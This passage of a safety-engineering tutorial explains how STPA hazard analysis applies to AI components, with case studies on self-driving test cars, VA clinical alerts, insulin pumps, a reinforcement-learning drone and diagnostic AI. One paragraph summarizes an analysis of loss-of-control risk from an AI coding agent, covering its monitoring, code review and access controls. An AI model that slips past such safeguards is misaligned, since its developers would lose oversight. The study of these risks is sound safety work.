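| Development team: correct the detector's weaknesses | Release a new version | Which situations led to errors | Safety drivers' reports, recordings |

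Analysts often make their first findings when they fill in the last column. If the car has no display of detected objects, the safety driver can see a pedestrian but can't tell whether the software has detected them until the car fails to slow down. If the developers report only one average test score, the manager has the authority to keep cars off the road in snow but no basis for deciding when to do so. In both cases an arrow is missing from the control structure, and the analysts can report it before anyone has listed any unsafe control actions.

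Leveson and Thomas mention other flaws that a drawing can expose. Feedback may go to someone who cannot act on it, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same component with no way to detect the conflict. The safety driver and the driving software can both brake and steer, so the analysts should ask which command takes effect and how each controller learns what the other has done.

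Beginners sometimes struggle to decide who controls whom. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal, and usually monitors the process and intervenes when that goal is at risk. Triggering a response is not enough to make someone a controller. A pilot who declares an emergency causes air traffic control to respond, but the message is still feedback, because the pilot doesn't manage the airspace.

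### Where to put the AI component

An AI component can appear in the diagram as a sensor, an adviser, a controller or a controlled process. The pedestrian detector could be any of these, depending on how the company uses it and which part of the system the analysts are studying.

| Placement | Arrangement | What analysts can see | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The detector lists objects, and hand-written code decides whether to brake | How wrong information leads to a wrong command | Choices inside the detector, such as when to report nothing |
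| Adviser | The detector sounds a warning, and a human driver brakes | What the driver knows and has time to check | How strongly the warnings determine what the driver does |
| Controller | A trained model turns camera images directly into braking | The contexts in which braking, or not braking, is unsafe | The people who chose its training data |
| Controlled process | The development team trains, tests and updates the detector | Who can change its behaviour, and what they learn about its errors | What happens on the road from one second to the next |

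Sensor placement needs the most care. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving sensors out of the diagram until step 4, when analysts look for causes. That works well for a wheel-speed gauge, but a learned detector would then appear only as an arrow labelled "objects", and step 3, which examines control actions, would not cover it. A sensible rule is to give a component its own box if it selects, ranks or suppresses information.

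*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a possible use of AI to filter alarms in nuclear plants. A disturbance can set off a flood of alarms, and operators often judge the state of the plant from the pattern. An AI filter could reduce the flood, but it would also change the pattern. If the analysts draw the filter as its own box in the control structure, "suppress an alarm" becomes a control action, and they have to ask when suppressing one would be dangerous.

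Bye also reports a trained agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller could not be used. Bye would allow something similar in a nuclear plant only if the agent were confined. This means that it has limited inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it for its intended use, and that separate safety systems deal with the consequences if it fails. Analysts can check confinement on a control diagram by counting the arrows that enter and leave the agent's box.

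Arrows can also appear later, when a component is put to a new use. A language model that searches old incident reports for engineers has no immediate influence on the plant, but it would if somebody connected it to the control room to give live advice. The analysts therefore need to ask where each output goes today, regardless of the component's original purpose.

### When an adviser becomes a controller

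A program's authority can differ from one screen to the next. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses software that can show a clinician an alert or impose a "hard stop", which blocks the clinician's order. *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a hard stop on a medically necessary treatment as an unsafe control action. An alert with the same error would still let the clinician place the order.

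An adviser can also gain authority without any change to its code. Rismani and colleagues point out that an early-warning system becomes a controller in effect once a hospital requires physicians to follow it. A shortage of time can have the same result. Suppose a welfare caseworker has six hours a day to deal with 120 recommendations from a program, and a proper check takes 12 minutes:

largest share the caseworker can check = 360 minutes ÷ (120 × 12 minutes) = 0.25

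At most 30 recommendations get a proper check. The caseworker approves the other 90 as a formality, so the program makes those decisions, even if the official procedure assigns every decision to a person.

Analysts can model this by drawing both arrangements. In the advisory version, the caseworker receives the recommendation as information, alongside the applicant's file, and can approve or refuse. In the other version, the program sits above the caseworker and the recommendation is a control action. The manager who set the workload or ordered staff to comply belongs above both, with one arrow for that order and another for the feedback from which the manager learns that the advice has been wrong. The feedback arrow is often missing. The analysts also write down when each version applies, for example "more than 30 recommendations a day", because they can use that condition as a context in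 step 3.

To find out which version is closer to reality, they can ask how long staff spend on a case, how often they overrule the program and what happens to them when they do. A low rate of overruling proves little by itself, since people also seldom overrule good advice.

Leveson and Thomas say that drawing a control action as feedback usually has little effect on the results. The analyst will skip it in step 3, but should find the same scenarios in step 4 when considering missing or late feedback. The VA work labeled alerts both ways. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) lists alerts among the information that clinicians get from the record system, and the full report, six months later, listed "generate an alert" as a control action. Leveson and Thomas are probably right about the alert itself. But an analyst who draws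 the component only as an adviser has no reason to add the manager's order to comply, or to notice that staff have no practical way to refuse, and may not find either in step 4.

### The process model of a learned component

According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), a process model includes the current state of the process, the ways the process can change, and the relationships that must hold among its variables. An engineer can point to the variable or line of code for each of these in a hand-written program, but not in a learned model.

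Analysts can still fill in much of the box from outside. The component's inputs limit what it can take into account, so a detector that receives one still image at a time has very little information about whether a pedestrian is speeding up. Tests show how the output changes when one condition changes. If detections drop when snow hides people's legs, the analysts can write "responds as if a figure without visible legs were not a person", together with the conditions they tested. They can use the training data to decide where to look next. They should mark each entry as known or inferred.

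The control algorithm of a learned component is the learned mapping from input to output, plus any ordinary code around it. Suppose a detector's training leads it to give a figure in the snow a 0.4 probability of being a pedestrian, and the driving software brakes only at 0.5 or above, so the car doesn't brake. A person chose that threshold, so "set the braking threshold" belongs in the diagram as a control action by the development team. This action needs its own feedback, such as how many pedestrians the software misses at that setting and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

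For a system that learns insulin doses by trial and reward, Rismani and colleagues treat the map of the environment as the process model and the reward model as the control algorithm. The second choice is questionable because the reward defines what training should aim for, which makes it closer to the controller's goal. The policy is the learned rule that turns readings into doses, and it can choose bad doses in conditions that training did not cover, even if the reward was well designed.

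When one model turns images directly into braking, analysts may not be able to separate the process model from the algorithm. If the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian, they can't tell whether the model failed to register the pedestrian or registered them and still didn't brake. They can draw the two as one box and continue the analysis, because failing to brake for a pedestrian is unsafe either way. The distinction matters when someone has to decide what to repair.

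### The person who supervises it

A supervisor's process model has to cover the AI as well as the road. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it, with the pilots' attempts to recover from a stall on Air France flight 447 as an example. A 2016 presentation with the same title divides a human controller's beliefs into those about the states of the process, its behaviours and the environment. It treats updating those beliefs and choosing an action as separate steps, each of which can go wrong.

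For the safety driver, the beliefs might look like this:

| Belief about | A belief that could be wrong | Feedback that could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The road | Nobody is about to cross | A clear view in all directions |
| What the AI can do | The car brakes for anyone in its path | Training that includes known misses, and notice of changes after an update |
| The AI's current mode | The software is still driving | A distinct sound whenever control returns to the driver |

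Misunderstanding what the software can do, not knowing whether it is on, and missing a signal call for different repairs. A driver who knows what the software can do may still crash after switching it off with a light touch on the pedal and not realizing it. Better training on what the software can do would not help, but a clearer signal that it is off might. If the signal lit up while the driver was watching a cyclist, the driver had feedback but missed it, so a second identical light would add little.

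Users' beliefs about a system's ability also need to be recorded separately from its actual ability. As Bye notes, engineers often say "trust" when they mean that a system performs well, but a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. Bye also distinguishes between explaining how automation works internally and showing what it is doing and why. Explaining the internal workings of a learned model may be impossible, but the safety driver mainly needs to see what the car is doing and why, for instance through a display of the people it has detected.

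In an MIT thesis, France used the extension to compare how four parking-assist designs with different levels of automation would affect the driver. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) applied it to the aircraft's safety pilot. These cases concern automation in general, so using the same model for supervisors of learned components is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Some training in human factors also helps. Harrington warns in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that analysts who know little about the subject may miss critical interactions, and offers them a process for finding these.

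### The loops that build and change the model

The car's braking loop takes a fraction of a second, while the loops that determine how the detector behaves take weeks or months. These slower loops need their own diagram, connected to the braking loop's diagram by the arrows the two diagrams share.

In this second diagram, a data team decides what to film and how to label it. Developers train the model on the labeled footage and test it, somebody approves a release, and reports come back from the road. Each of these people needs feedback from the next stage. Rismani and colleagues found that model developers often work with a dataset that another group collected earlier, and have no way to tell that group what is wrong with it. In their study of image generators, an analyst's safety requirements for the data reached the data scientists through a product manager, but no feedback showed whether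 the dataset met them. They suggest that the company may need a formal approval of data quality.

The diagram needs an arrow from each update to the supervisor as well as one to the car. A new version may detect people better in snow but worse at dusk, which would leave a safety driver who had learned how the old version behaved with a wrong process model.

The label on the incident-report arrow should list what the report contains, because "incident report" could mean a one-line note about damage to the car. To correct the detector, developers need the images, the software version, the weather and whether the safety driver stepped in. They also need reports of cases where the driver braked in time, because these are software errors that left no damage to report. The arrow should end at a person with the authority to withdraw a software version.

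### Clinical decision support at Veterans Affairs

The VA analysis shows what can happen to such loops in a large organisation. However, the alerts that Thomas and colleagues describe are based on rules that people write, and their report does not mention machine learning. One of Kim's examples is a rule that flags a patient who has been on a drug for a certain time without the recommended lab test.

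The VA runs 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones. Its health software includes two record systems and over 400 interfaces, according to *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, a companion report by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues. The STPA covered only clinical decision support on one of the record systems, Oracle Millennium, and focused on the clinicians and the health IT team to fit the contract period. Many of the scenarios came from interviews with subject-matter experts. The VA's health administration partly funded the companion work, and Leveson and Thomas co-wrote both reports, so the STPA is a demonstration by the method's developers, not an independent test.

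The analysts listed six losses, including staff burnout and harm to patients. Kim's slides show the control structure growing in layers, from the software to the clinicians, IT staff and patients, and then to vendors, insurers, regulators and standards bodies. At the centre of the structure, a clinician asks for a rule, a clinical council for that specialty reviews the request, and the health IT team decides whether the rule is feasible and writes it. The program then shows alerts to clinicians. No controller had formal responsibility for checking that a rule still worked after release.

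Thomas and colleagues group their findings into seven systemic factors:

| Systemic factor | What they found |
|---|---|
| Unused, delayed and missing feedback | Nobody monitors the data on how rules perform, logs disappear after 30 days, and news of the vendor's updates is unreliable |
| Reactive monitoring | The IT team mostly learns of a broken rule when a clinician chooses to report it |
| Resource constraints | Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, and overloaded servers may delay or drop alerts |
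| Inadequate oversight | Neither the vendor nor the VA does an effective hazard analysis, and no government rule appears to require one |
| Competing priorities | Specialties want different behaviour from the same rule |
| Lack of clinical rule ownership | Nobody tracks whether rules match current guidelines, and many groups assume that the IT team does |
| Inadequate learning from past events | The IT team gets no structured feedback from investigations, even when a rule caused the harm |

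The three feedback problems need different repairs. The first is that the VA can learn little from its override data. Clinicians override roughly 90% of alerts, but that figure includes purely informational messages whose only button is "OK", and nobody has the job of separating these out. The second is delay, which affects the vendor's own rules. These make up about a third of the total, and some are several versions behind. The third is that live rules are not linked to the reasons for them, although staff carefully record each reason when they approve the rule.

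Kim adds that when no alert appears, the IT team may wrongly assume that the rule is working as intended. Alerts are absent both when the rule is broken and when no patient meets its criteria, so the team would need another way to check it, such as a test patient whose record should always trigger the alert.

A routine event can also become dangerous because of a rule that copies a patient's latest measured weight into the field that determines drug doses. Hospital wards value this rule because staff often forget to enter the weight. But oncologists need the weight to stay fixed during chemotherapy, so weighing a patient at a primary care visit makes the treatment plan inaccurate, and somebody has to review it by hand.

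The report recommends a formal owner for the rules, active monitoring of guidelines and drug codes, better notice from the vendor, enough staff, and investigations whose findings go back to the IT team. The problem is probably not limited to the VA. In a 2016 survey cited in the report, 93% of chief medical information officers had seen at least one malfunction of such software in the past year.

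Most of these gaps would matter at least as much for a trained model, which can also fail silently and change with a vendor's update. The fix for missing reasons, which is to record the purpose of each written rule, is harder to apply because a trained model has no separate rule for each behaviour. The nearest substitute is a record of the model's intended use, training data and test conditions.

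### How much detail to draw

STPA can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process. Rismani and colleagues suggest a first drawing with three or four controllers and controlled processes, and four or five control actions. This is enough detail for a discussion, and the analysts can add more where the discussion gets stuck.

Vague labels such as "commands" or "status" are a sign that a diagram is too coarse. So is a box that contains people with different information or aims. If the VA's clinical councils shared one box, the diagram could show them asking for the weight rule but not the conflict between the wards and oncology. An arrow that covers several commands, each dangerous in different circumstances, is also a sign, because the analysts can't write a clear context for it in step 3.

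A diagram is too dense when it shows equipment instead of control. A remote pilot's command might pass through a button, an encoder, a radio transmitter and a satellite, but Leveson and Thomas would begin with one arrow from the pilot to the aircraft. They also draw two or three pilots as one flight crew at first. Analysts can usually merge boxes that have the same responsibilities and receive the same information. Another bad sign is that the people the diagram represents can't find themselves on it.

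To refine one part of the control structure, the analysts replace its box with more detailed ones and keep the arrows around it. For the weight rule, they would replace the single council with one for the wards and one for oncology, and divide the responsibilities between them. Each would have an arrow to the IT team for requesting rules and would need to hear what the other had requested. The analysts then check that every arrow that reached the old box ends at one of the new ones. If none of the new boxes receives "news of updated guidelines", either nobody at the VA has that job or the analysts have left somebody out.

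## Finding the contexts in which a control action is unsafe

The control structure shows which commands each controller can give. In step 3 of STPA, analysts work out when each of these commands would be unsafe.

### The four types and the five parts

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can lead to a hazard. Suppose that H-1 for the self-driving test car is that the car comes too close to another road user. The brake command then supplies an example of each type:

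| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The driving software does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path [H-1] |
| Given | The driving software brakes hard while the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind [H-1] |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The driving software brakes more than TBD seconds after a pedestrian steps into the car's path [H-1] |
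| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The driving software releases the brakes while a pedestrian is still crossing in front of the car [H-1] |

"TBD" means "to be determined" and marks a number that engineers must supply later. The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. If the car had separate commands to start and stop braking, releasing the brakes early would be a "stop" command given too early, and the analysts would find the same problem in the timing category.

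The controller can also give an action in the wrong amount or direction. Braking gently for a pedestrian ten metres away is a UCA even though the software did brake. One type may therefore yield several UCAs or none.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof doesn't cover the contexts in which an action is unsafe, and most of the work in step 3 is finding them.

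A well-formed UCA has five parts:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driving software | does not give | the brake command | while a pedestrian is in the car's path | [H-1] |

The link also helps analysts check step 1. Hard braking on a clear road could throw a frail passenger against the seat in front, even if nothing comes near the car. H-1 does not cover this, so the analysts should add the missing hazard.

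Leveson and Thomas advise teams to keep a UCA even when something else, such as the safety driver, would catch the mistake, though teams are often tempted to drop it. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the safety driver isn't watching the road. Having a safety driver in the car also wouldn't justify designing the software to ignore pedestrians.

### Repairing a badly written UCA

Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, examines an autonomous machine that moves goods around an industrial site in Nordic weather. One UCA is that the traffic control system sends the machine a drive command, but "the command is not adjusted to the given operational context". This UCA includes a source, a type and an action, but it mentions the context without specifying it.

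The guide contains the details needed to fix the entry. The machine and its load weigh about 30 tonnes, it drives at 20 to 30 km/h, and slippery roads lengthen its braking distance. A better entry would be "The traffic control system sends a loaded machine along the route at normal speed while the road is icy", with the original links to hazards. People near the route and a wide load that blocks the machine's sensors would each need a separate entry, because a vague UCA often covers several specific ones.

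A quick way to check the wording is to invert it into a constraint on the controller. An engineer can test "The system must not send a loaded machine out at normal speed while the road is icy", but not "The system must adjust its commands to the operational context". The specific version also prompts someone to ask how the system would detect the ice. Berger leaves constraints until after the loss scenarios to save effort, but a team that follows this advice can still try the inversion mentally.

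Two other mistakes put the wrong thing in the place of the context:

| Badly written | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software brakes, resulting in a collision | It gives the outcome, so nobody can tell when braking is dangerous | The driving software brakes hard while a lorry is close behind |
| The driving software does not brake because it registers the pedestrian as a shadow | It gives a cause, which belongs in step 4 | The driving software does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path |

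The context in an unsafe control action (UCA) has to be the true state of the world, even if the controller's process model differs from it. An analyst who writes in the UCA that the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow will look for ways to prevent that mistake, and may miss other causes, such as snow hiding the pedestrian.

### Context tables

Analysts who fill in the four types from memory tend to find the contexts they already had in mind. Thomas's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes a more systematic procedure. The analyst picks one control action and uses the hazards and the feedback in the control structure to list the variables that decide whether it is safe. The analyst then assigns each variable a set of values and makes a table with one row for each combination. For each row, the analyst judges whether the action would be hazardous if given, given too early or given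 too late. A second table covers the cases where the controller does not give the action.

For a train's "open doors" command, the variables include whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Each variable's values can be coarse, but they must cover every possibility. For example, "open" and "closed" are not enough to describe a door, because it can also be partly open.

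The number of rows is the product of the numbers of values, so it grows quickly. *An STPA Primer* describes several ways to limit it:

- The analyst can use one broad variable for many specific ones. "Emergency" can stand for fire, smoke and toxic gas, since all of them require an evacuation.
- A continuous quantity needs only the divisions that affect the hazard. For the doors, it matters whether the train is moving but not how fast.
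- Rows that differ only in an irrelevant variable can merge. If the train is moving, keeping the doors closed is safe whatever the other values are.
- A few general rules can fill in a large table, and software can then check for rows that no rule covers or on which two rules disagree.

Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, applies this to a valve that can isolate a nuclear plant's steam generator. The context has four variables with two values each, three for possible pipe ruptures and one for the state of the other cooling systems, so the table has 16 rows. Three rules were enough to fill in the table for not closing the valve. Thomas compared it with the table for closing the valve and found seven contexts that were hazardous either way. In these, a pipe has burst and the other cooling is inadequate, so an open valve may spread contamination,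 while a closed one cuts off the only cooling that works. Valve software alone cannot resolve this conflict. The designers have to decide which option is least bad, and the tables let them do so before an accident.

### An insulin pump in 72 cells

An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor on the patient's body, and its software decides how much insulin to give. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) names over-dosing and under-dosing as the main hazards. In STPA's form, these hazards are that the patient has more insulin than their body needs (H-1) or less than it needs (H-2).

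Take the action "deliver extra insulin", meaning insulin on top of a steady background rate. To keep the example small, assume that the patient's glucose starts in the normal range and that no earlier dose is still working. Three variables seem to matter:

- glucose is falling, steady or rising
- a meal is announced (the patient has told the pump), unannounced, or there is none
- the sensor reading is valid or stale (too old to rely on)

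That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts. With four types of unsafe action, the analyst has 18 × 4 = 72 cells to judge.

Most of them can merge. Insulin acts on the body and not on the sensor reading, so once the analyst has fixed what the glucose is really doing, the age of the reading does not change whether a dose is harmful. Nor does it matter to the body whether the patient announced the meal. This leaves four rows and 16 cells:

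| True state | Contexts merged | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling or steady, no meal | 4 | Safe | H-1 | Same as "given" | Earlier dose runs on: H-1 |
| Rising, with or without a meal | 6 | H-2 | Safe if the amount is right | Too late: H-2 | Too short: H-2; too long: H-1 |
| Steady, with a meal | 4 | H-2 | Safe if the amount is right | Long before the food acts: H-1; too late: H-2 | Too short: H-2; too long: H-1 |
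| Falling, with a meal | 4 | H-2 once the food acts | H-1 until the food acts | Too early: H-1; too late: H-2 | Too short: H-2; too long: H-1 |

The analyst can write UCAs from the cells, for example "The dosing software delivers extra insulin while the patient's glucose is falling and there is no meal [H-1]". A yes-or-no judgement is sometimes too crude. In the bottom row, the patient is about to eat while their glucose is falling, so they do need insulin, but not yet.

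A merged table shows which contexts are unsafe but not whether the software can recognize them, so before merging rows, analysts should mark the ones that the controller can't tell apart. According to *An STPA Primer*, a controller can act safely only if its process model can distinguish the safe contexts from the unsafe ones. With a stale reading, the software cannot distinguish falling glucose from rising glucose. Extra insulin is unsafe in the first case and withholding it is unsafe in the second, so no fixed rule for this command is safe in both. As with the steam valve, the solution has to come from another part of the design. The pump could return to its background rate and alert the patient to do a finger-prick test. "Alert the patient" is then a control action with its own table, in which the age of the reading matters a great deal.

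The list of values has a gap as well. "Valid or stale" leaves out a fresh reading that is wrong.

### What an omitted variable hides

Suppose a patient announces lunch while their glucose is steady and the sensor is working. The software delivers the right amount of insulin for the meal, and the table lists this action as safe. The patient then cycles home. The exercise makes their muscles take up more glucose and strengthens the effect of the insulin, so their glucose falls until they faint in traffic.

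The bicycle ride is the initiating event, and it is context-dependent because the same ride without a recent dose might have done no harm. An analyst would not have found it from the table, since exercise is not one of the variables and the relevant cell is marked "safe". A finished table covers only combinations of the variables that somebody thought of, so it can mislead by looking exhaustive once all 72 cells are filled in.

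Adding exercise with two values would double the table to 36 contexts and 144 cells. Two values may not be enough, because the effect of exercise can last for hours after the patient stops. Analysts cannot add every variable, so it is better to question the cells marked "safe". They can ask a patient or a diabetes nurse to describe a day when a dose marked "safe" would have been wrong. The patient or nurse would probably also mention illness and alcohol.

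Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) carried out a more realistic version of this analysis in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Their variables are the glucose level compared with its target, the insulin still active in the body, and the rates at which both are changing. They combined these with four commands (decrease, increase, stop or keep the insulin rate) and derived 12 rules. One rule forbids decreasing the insulin rate when glucose is above target and rising, and active insulin is below a threshold and falling.

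The analysts did not need to know that threshold in advance. Zhou and colleagues injected 882 faults per patient into simulations of 20 patients, then used an optimisation procedure to fit the thresholds to the runs that ended in a hazard. They built the rules into a monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. In the simulations, the monitor's corrections prevented 54% of the hazards.

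However, the simulated patients neither ate nor exercised during the 12 hours of each run, and the researchers assumed that the monitor received valid sensor data. The simulations therefore cover only three of the 18 contexts above, those with no meal and a valid reading. The fitted thresholds may suit a patient who is asleep, but there is no reason to expect them to hold for one who is exercising.

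### Why AI outputs are harder to tabulate

A context table needs a short list of actions and a short list of conditions, and AI components often have neither.

Some learned controllers can choose any steering angle or any dose, so "given" covers an endless range of actions. Analysts can divide this range into too little, too much and the wrong direction, and leave the exact limits open until they have data to set them, as in the insulin study. Those limits may not hold in conditions the data don't cover.

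Free text is harder to analyze. A language model that advises a nurse has one control action on the diagram, "give advice", but the advice could be about anything. Analysts can classify the text by what the recipient would do with it, such as give a drug, withhold a drug or call a doctor, and make a table for each class. But a class may group together sentences that differ in one potentially fatal detail, such as the position of a decimal point. Developers could instead restrict the model to a fixed menu of replies, which makes the analysis much easier but removes much of the reason for using a language model.

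Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which analyzes an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They kept the analysis at a high level because a full model of the monitoring, code review and access controls would have been too dense to use. One of the eight hazards they identified is that the safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities. That wording covers situations nobody could list, but the company can act on it only if it can measure those capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also expect other analysts to identify different hazards from the same sources.

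Behaviour that varies between runs causes less trouble in step 3 than one might expect. An action belongs on the list if it could happen in that context, however rarely. With a language model, though, almost any output could happen, and a list of everything conceivable helps nobody to decide what to fix first. Teams can run the model many times in each context to see what it tends to do, but rare behaviour takes a lot of runs to find. If a model acts unsafely in 1% of runs, the chance that 20 runs miss it is

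0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

The hardest problem is that some unsafe contexts can't be listed, because nobody knows which features of its input a model depends on. The company can restrict the system to conditions it has tested, such as daylight and dry roads, but this makes the system less useful, and something has to detect when the system leaves those conditions. Alternatively, the team can search for dangerous contexts by experiment.

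### Searching by experiment: RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning policies. Such a policy turns sensor readings directly into commands, so it has no separate planning or braking module to analyse, and nobody could judge every command in every state. The method has three main parts.

For the analysis, the analysts first split the mission into subtasks by phase, by patterns in the policy's internal activity or by expert judgement. Each subtask then gets its own test scenarios and list of unsafe control actions. The policy still trains on the whole mission, because dividing the training could lose strategies that span several phases.

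The analysts then do perturbation testing, in which they disturb the system step by step and record where it starts to go wrong. The disturbances include sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delayed readings, sluggish or noisy motors, wind, fog and moving obstacles.

Finally, they use the results to limit the conditions in which the policy may operate and to change the training, for example by adding wind or penalising risky behaviour. Then they repeat the analysis on the new policy.

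They tried this on a simulated quadrotor drone that delivers packages in a forest. The requirements were a top speed of 15 m/s, at least 0.25 m between the drone and any obstacle, and delivery within 0.5 m of the target. After 20 million training steps, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover obstacle avoidance, with 20 runs for each scenario whose flight paths they show:

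| Scenario | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Cluster of three trees, no wind | 90% |

The top row shows the most instructive result. The drone got past the tree every time, but it came closer than the minimum separation of 0.25 m. Violating this separation is the first hazard the researchers list, and an ordinary evaluation would have missed it because the success rate was 100%.

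Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the separation violations, or with a 5% failure rate at that wind speed. Even 20 successes out of 20 are weak evidence, because a policy that fails in 13% of runs has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all 20.

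Their UCAs could also be more specific. They attribute most failures to the policy not avoiding obstacles "with sufficient magnitude", and none of the four UCAs for this subtask mentions wind, although the tests identified it. The finding would be easier to use as "The policy steers too weakly around a tree while the wind is 9 m/s or more [H-1]". In this form, the perturbation tests give the analysts a context to write down, which the insulin table could not do.

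These runs can reveal unsafe contexts only for disturbances that somebody chose to include. Testing eight kinds of disturbance at five levels each would require 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, or nearly eight million runs at 20 runs per combination. The researchers propose sampling the more important regions to reduce this number. The published results do not include the cluster of trees in wind, where a forest drone would probably have the most trouble.

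The researchers fed these results back into training by adding three million steps at each wind level and a penalty for coming too close to obstacles. They left the retraining results for a later publication, so it remains unknown whether retraining removed the unsafe behaviour or introduced new kinds.

### Clinicians using diagnostic AI

Many AI systems leave the final decision to a person, in the hope that the person will notice when the model is out of its depth. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, used STPA to ask how that could fail. Their system consists of a clinician, a diagnostic program and a module that explains the program's output. They name five hazards:

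1. The clinician relies too heavily on the program.
2. The clinician is averse to its advice.
3. Its explanations are inconsistent or unclear.
4. Communication between clinician and program breaks down.
5. The clinician's understanding does not match the program's output.

From five control actions they derived 12 UCAs, such as a misleading diagnosis from the program or a clinician who does not verify it, and then 22 loss scenarios. These led to six guidelines, which the researchers built into a prototype interface:

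| Guideline | Feature of the prototype |
|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | Structured panels and a summary written by a language model |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Status indicators and a confidence score |
| Let clinicians ask for more explanation | Buttons and interactive queries |
| Encourage neither too much trust nor too little | Prompts to reflect and reminders to verify |
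| Keep different explanations consistent | A score for how far they agree |
| Limit mental effort | A clean layout that reveals detail gradually |

Over-reliance is a cause by the tests for stating hazards in step 1, like the judge's misunderstanding in the COMPAS example. One could defend listing it as a hazard by drawing the boundary around the interaction alone, since it is a lasting condition of the relationship between clinician and program. But the losses include harm to the patient, and the hazard leading to that harm would be closer to "The patient's diagnosis does not match their condition". Hagiwara and colleagues list inaccurate diagnoses as a loss rather than a hazard.

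The choice of hazard affects what the analysis can find. If over-reliance is the hazard, a clinician creates it by accepting a correct diagnosis without checking, but not by checking carefully and being misled by a poor image. This choice also produces UCAs without contexts, because "does not verify the diagnosis" already amounts to over-reliance. If a wrong diagnosis is the hazard, the analyst would have to write something like "The clinician confirms a benign result while the lesion is a melanoma", and then ask when that is likely to happen.

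The researchers excluded data quality, algorithm failures and the imaging equipment from this study to concentrate on the interaction. A clinic's purchase of a new camera might therefore lead to an accident that their analysis could not trace. One of their UCAs is the program giving a misleading diagnosis, but the conditions that would cause this are largely out of scope.

### Disagreement between explanations as a warning

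Hagiwara and colleagues also propose a way to warn clinicians about unforeseen cases. Several techniques are meant to show what an image classifier based its answer on. If two of them give conflicting results for the same image, the model's reasoning may be ambiguous, and the clinician should look more closely.

They tested this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two of the techniques, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, highlight the regions of an image that influenced the classifier. The researchers measured their agreement as intersection over union:

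IoU = area that both highlight ÷ area that at least one highlights

The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The mean was 0.13, about the score for two 100-pixel regions that share 23 pixels. Two other techniques rate the influence of concepts rather than regions. Their mean agreement, measured instead by cosine similarity, was 0.70, with a wide spread.

The researchers treat scores of 0.4 or below as low agreement. Scores on the region measure had a mean of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, so at most about 12% of the images can have scored above 0.4, however the scores were distributed. A warning based on this threshold would appear for at least about 88% of patients, giving a clinician little reason to treat any one of them differently.

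The study's worked example has the same problem. The program confidently labels an unusual mole as melanoma, and the agreement score of 0.363 is supposed to be low enough to prompt a second look. But that score is more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the two techniques agreed unusually well on this image. Scores may be low in general partly because Grad-CAM tends to highlight broad patches, while integrated gradients tends to highlight scattered pixels.

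Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can agree on a wrong answer and disagree about a right one, and that they have not yet tested the interface with clinicians. They could run a more basic check without clinicians by comparing the program's error rates on images with low and high agreement. If the rates are the same, clinicians cannot use the score to spot a wrong diagnosis. If they differ, the researchers could also use the data to set the threshold.

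## Tracing unsafe actions back to initiating events

An unsafe control action (UCA) describes what a controller might do and the context in which it would be dangerous, but not why the controller would do it. If the driving software does not brake while a pedestrian is in the car's path, the cause could be a loose cable, snow on the camera or a threshold set too high, and each needs a different fix. In step 4 of STPA, analysts identify these possible causes and record them as loss scenarios. The scenarios contain the initiating events, usually mixed with conditions that have existed for months.

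### Why a controller acts unsafely, and why a safe action can fail

Analysts first ask why the controller would act unsafely. The usual answers fall under four headings, shown here for the self-driving test car:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| The control algorithm is flawed | The software brakes only for objects that have been in view for half a second, and a child runs out from behind a van |
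| The process model is wrong | The software registers a man standing in the road as a cyclist who is about to leave it |
| Feedback is missing, late or wrong | Snow covers the camera |
| Another input conflicts with the feedback | A remote operator has told the car that the road is clear |

The headings overlap because a wrong process model usually has a cause of its own. "The software registers a cyclist" is therefore only a partial explanation, and the analyst still has to find out what caused the error before anyone can prevent it.

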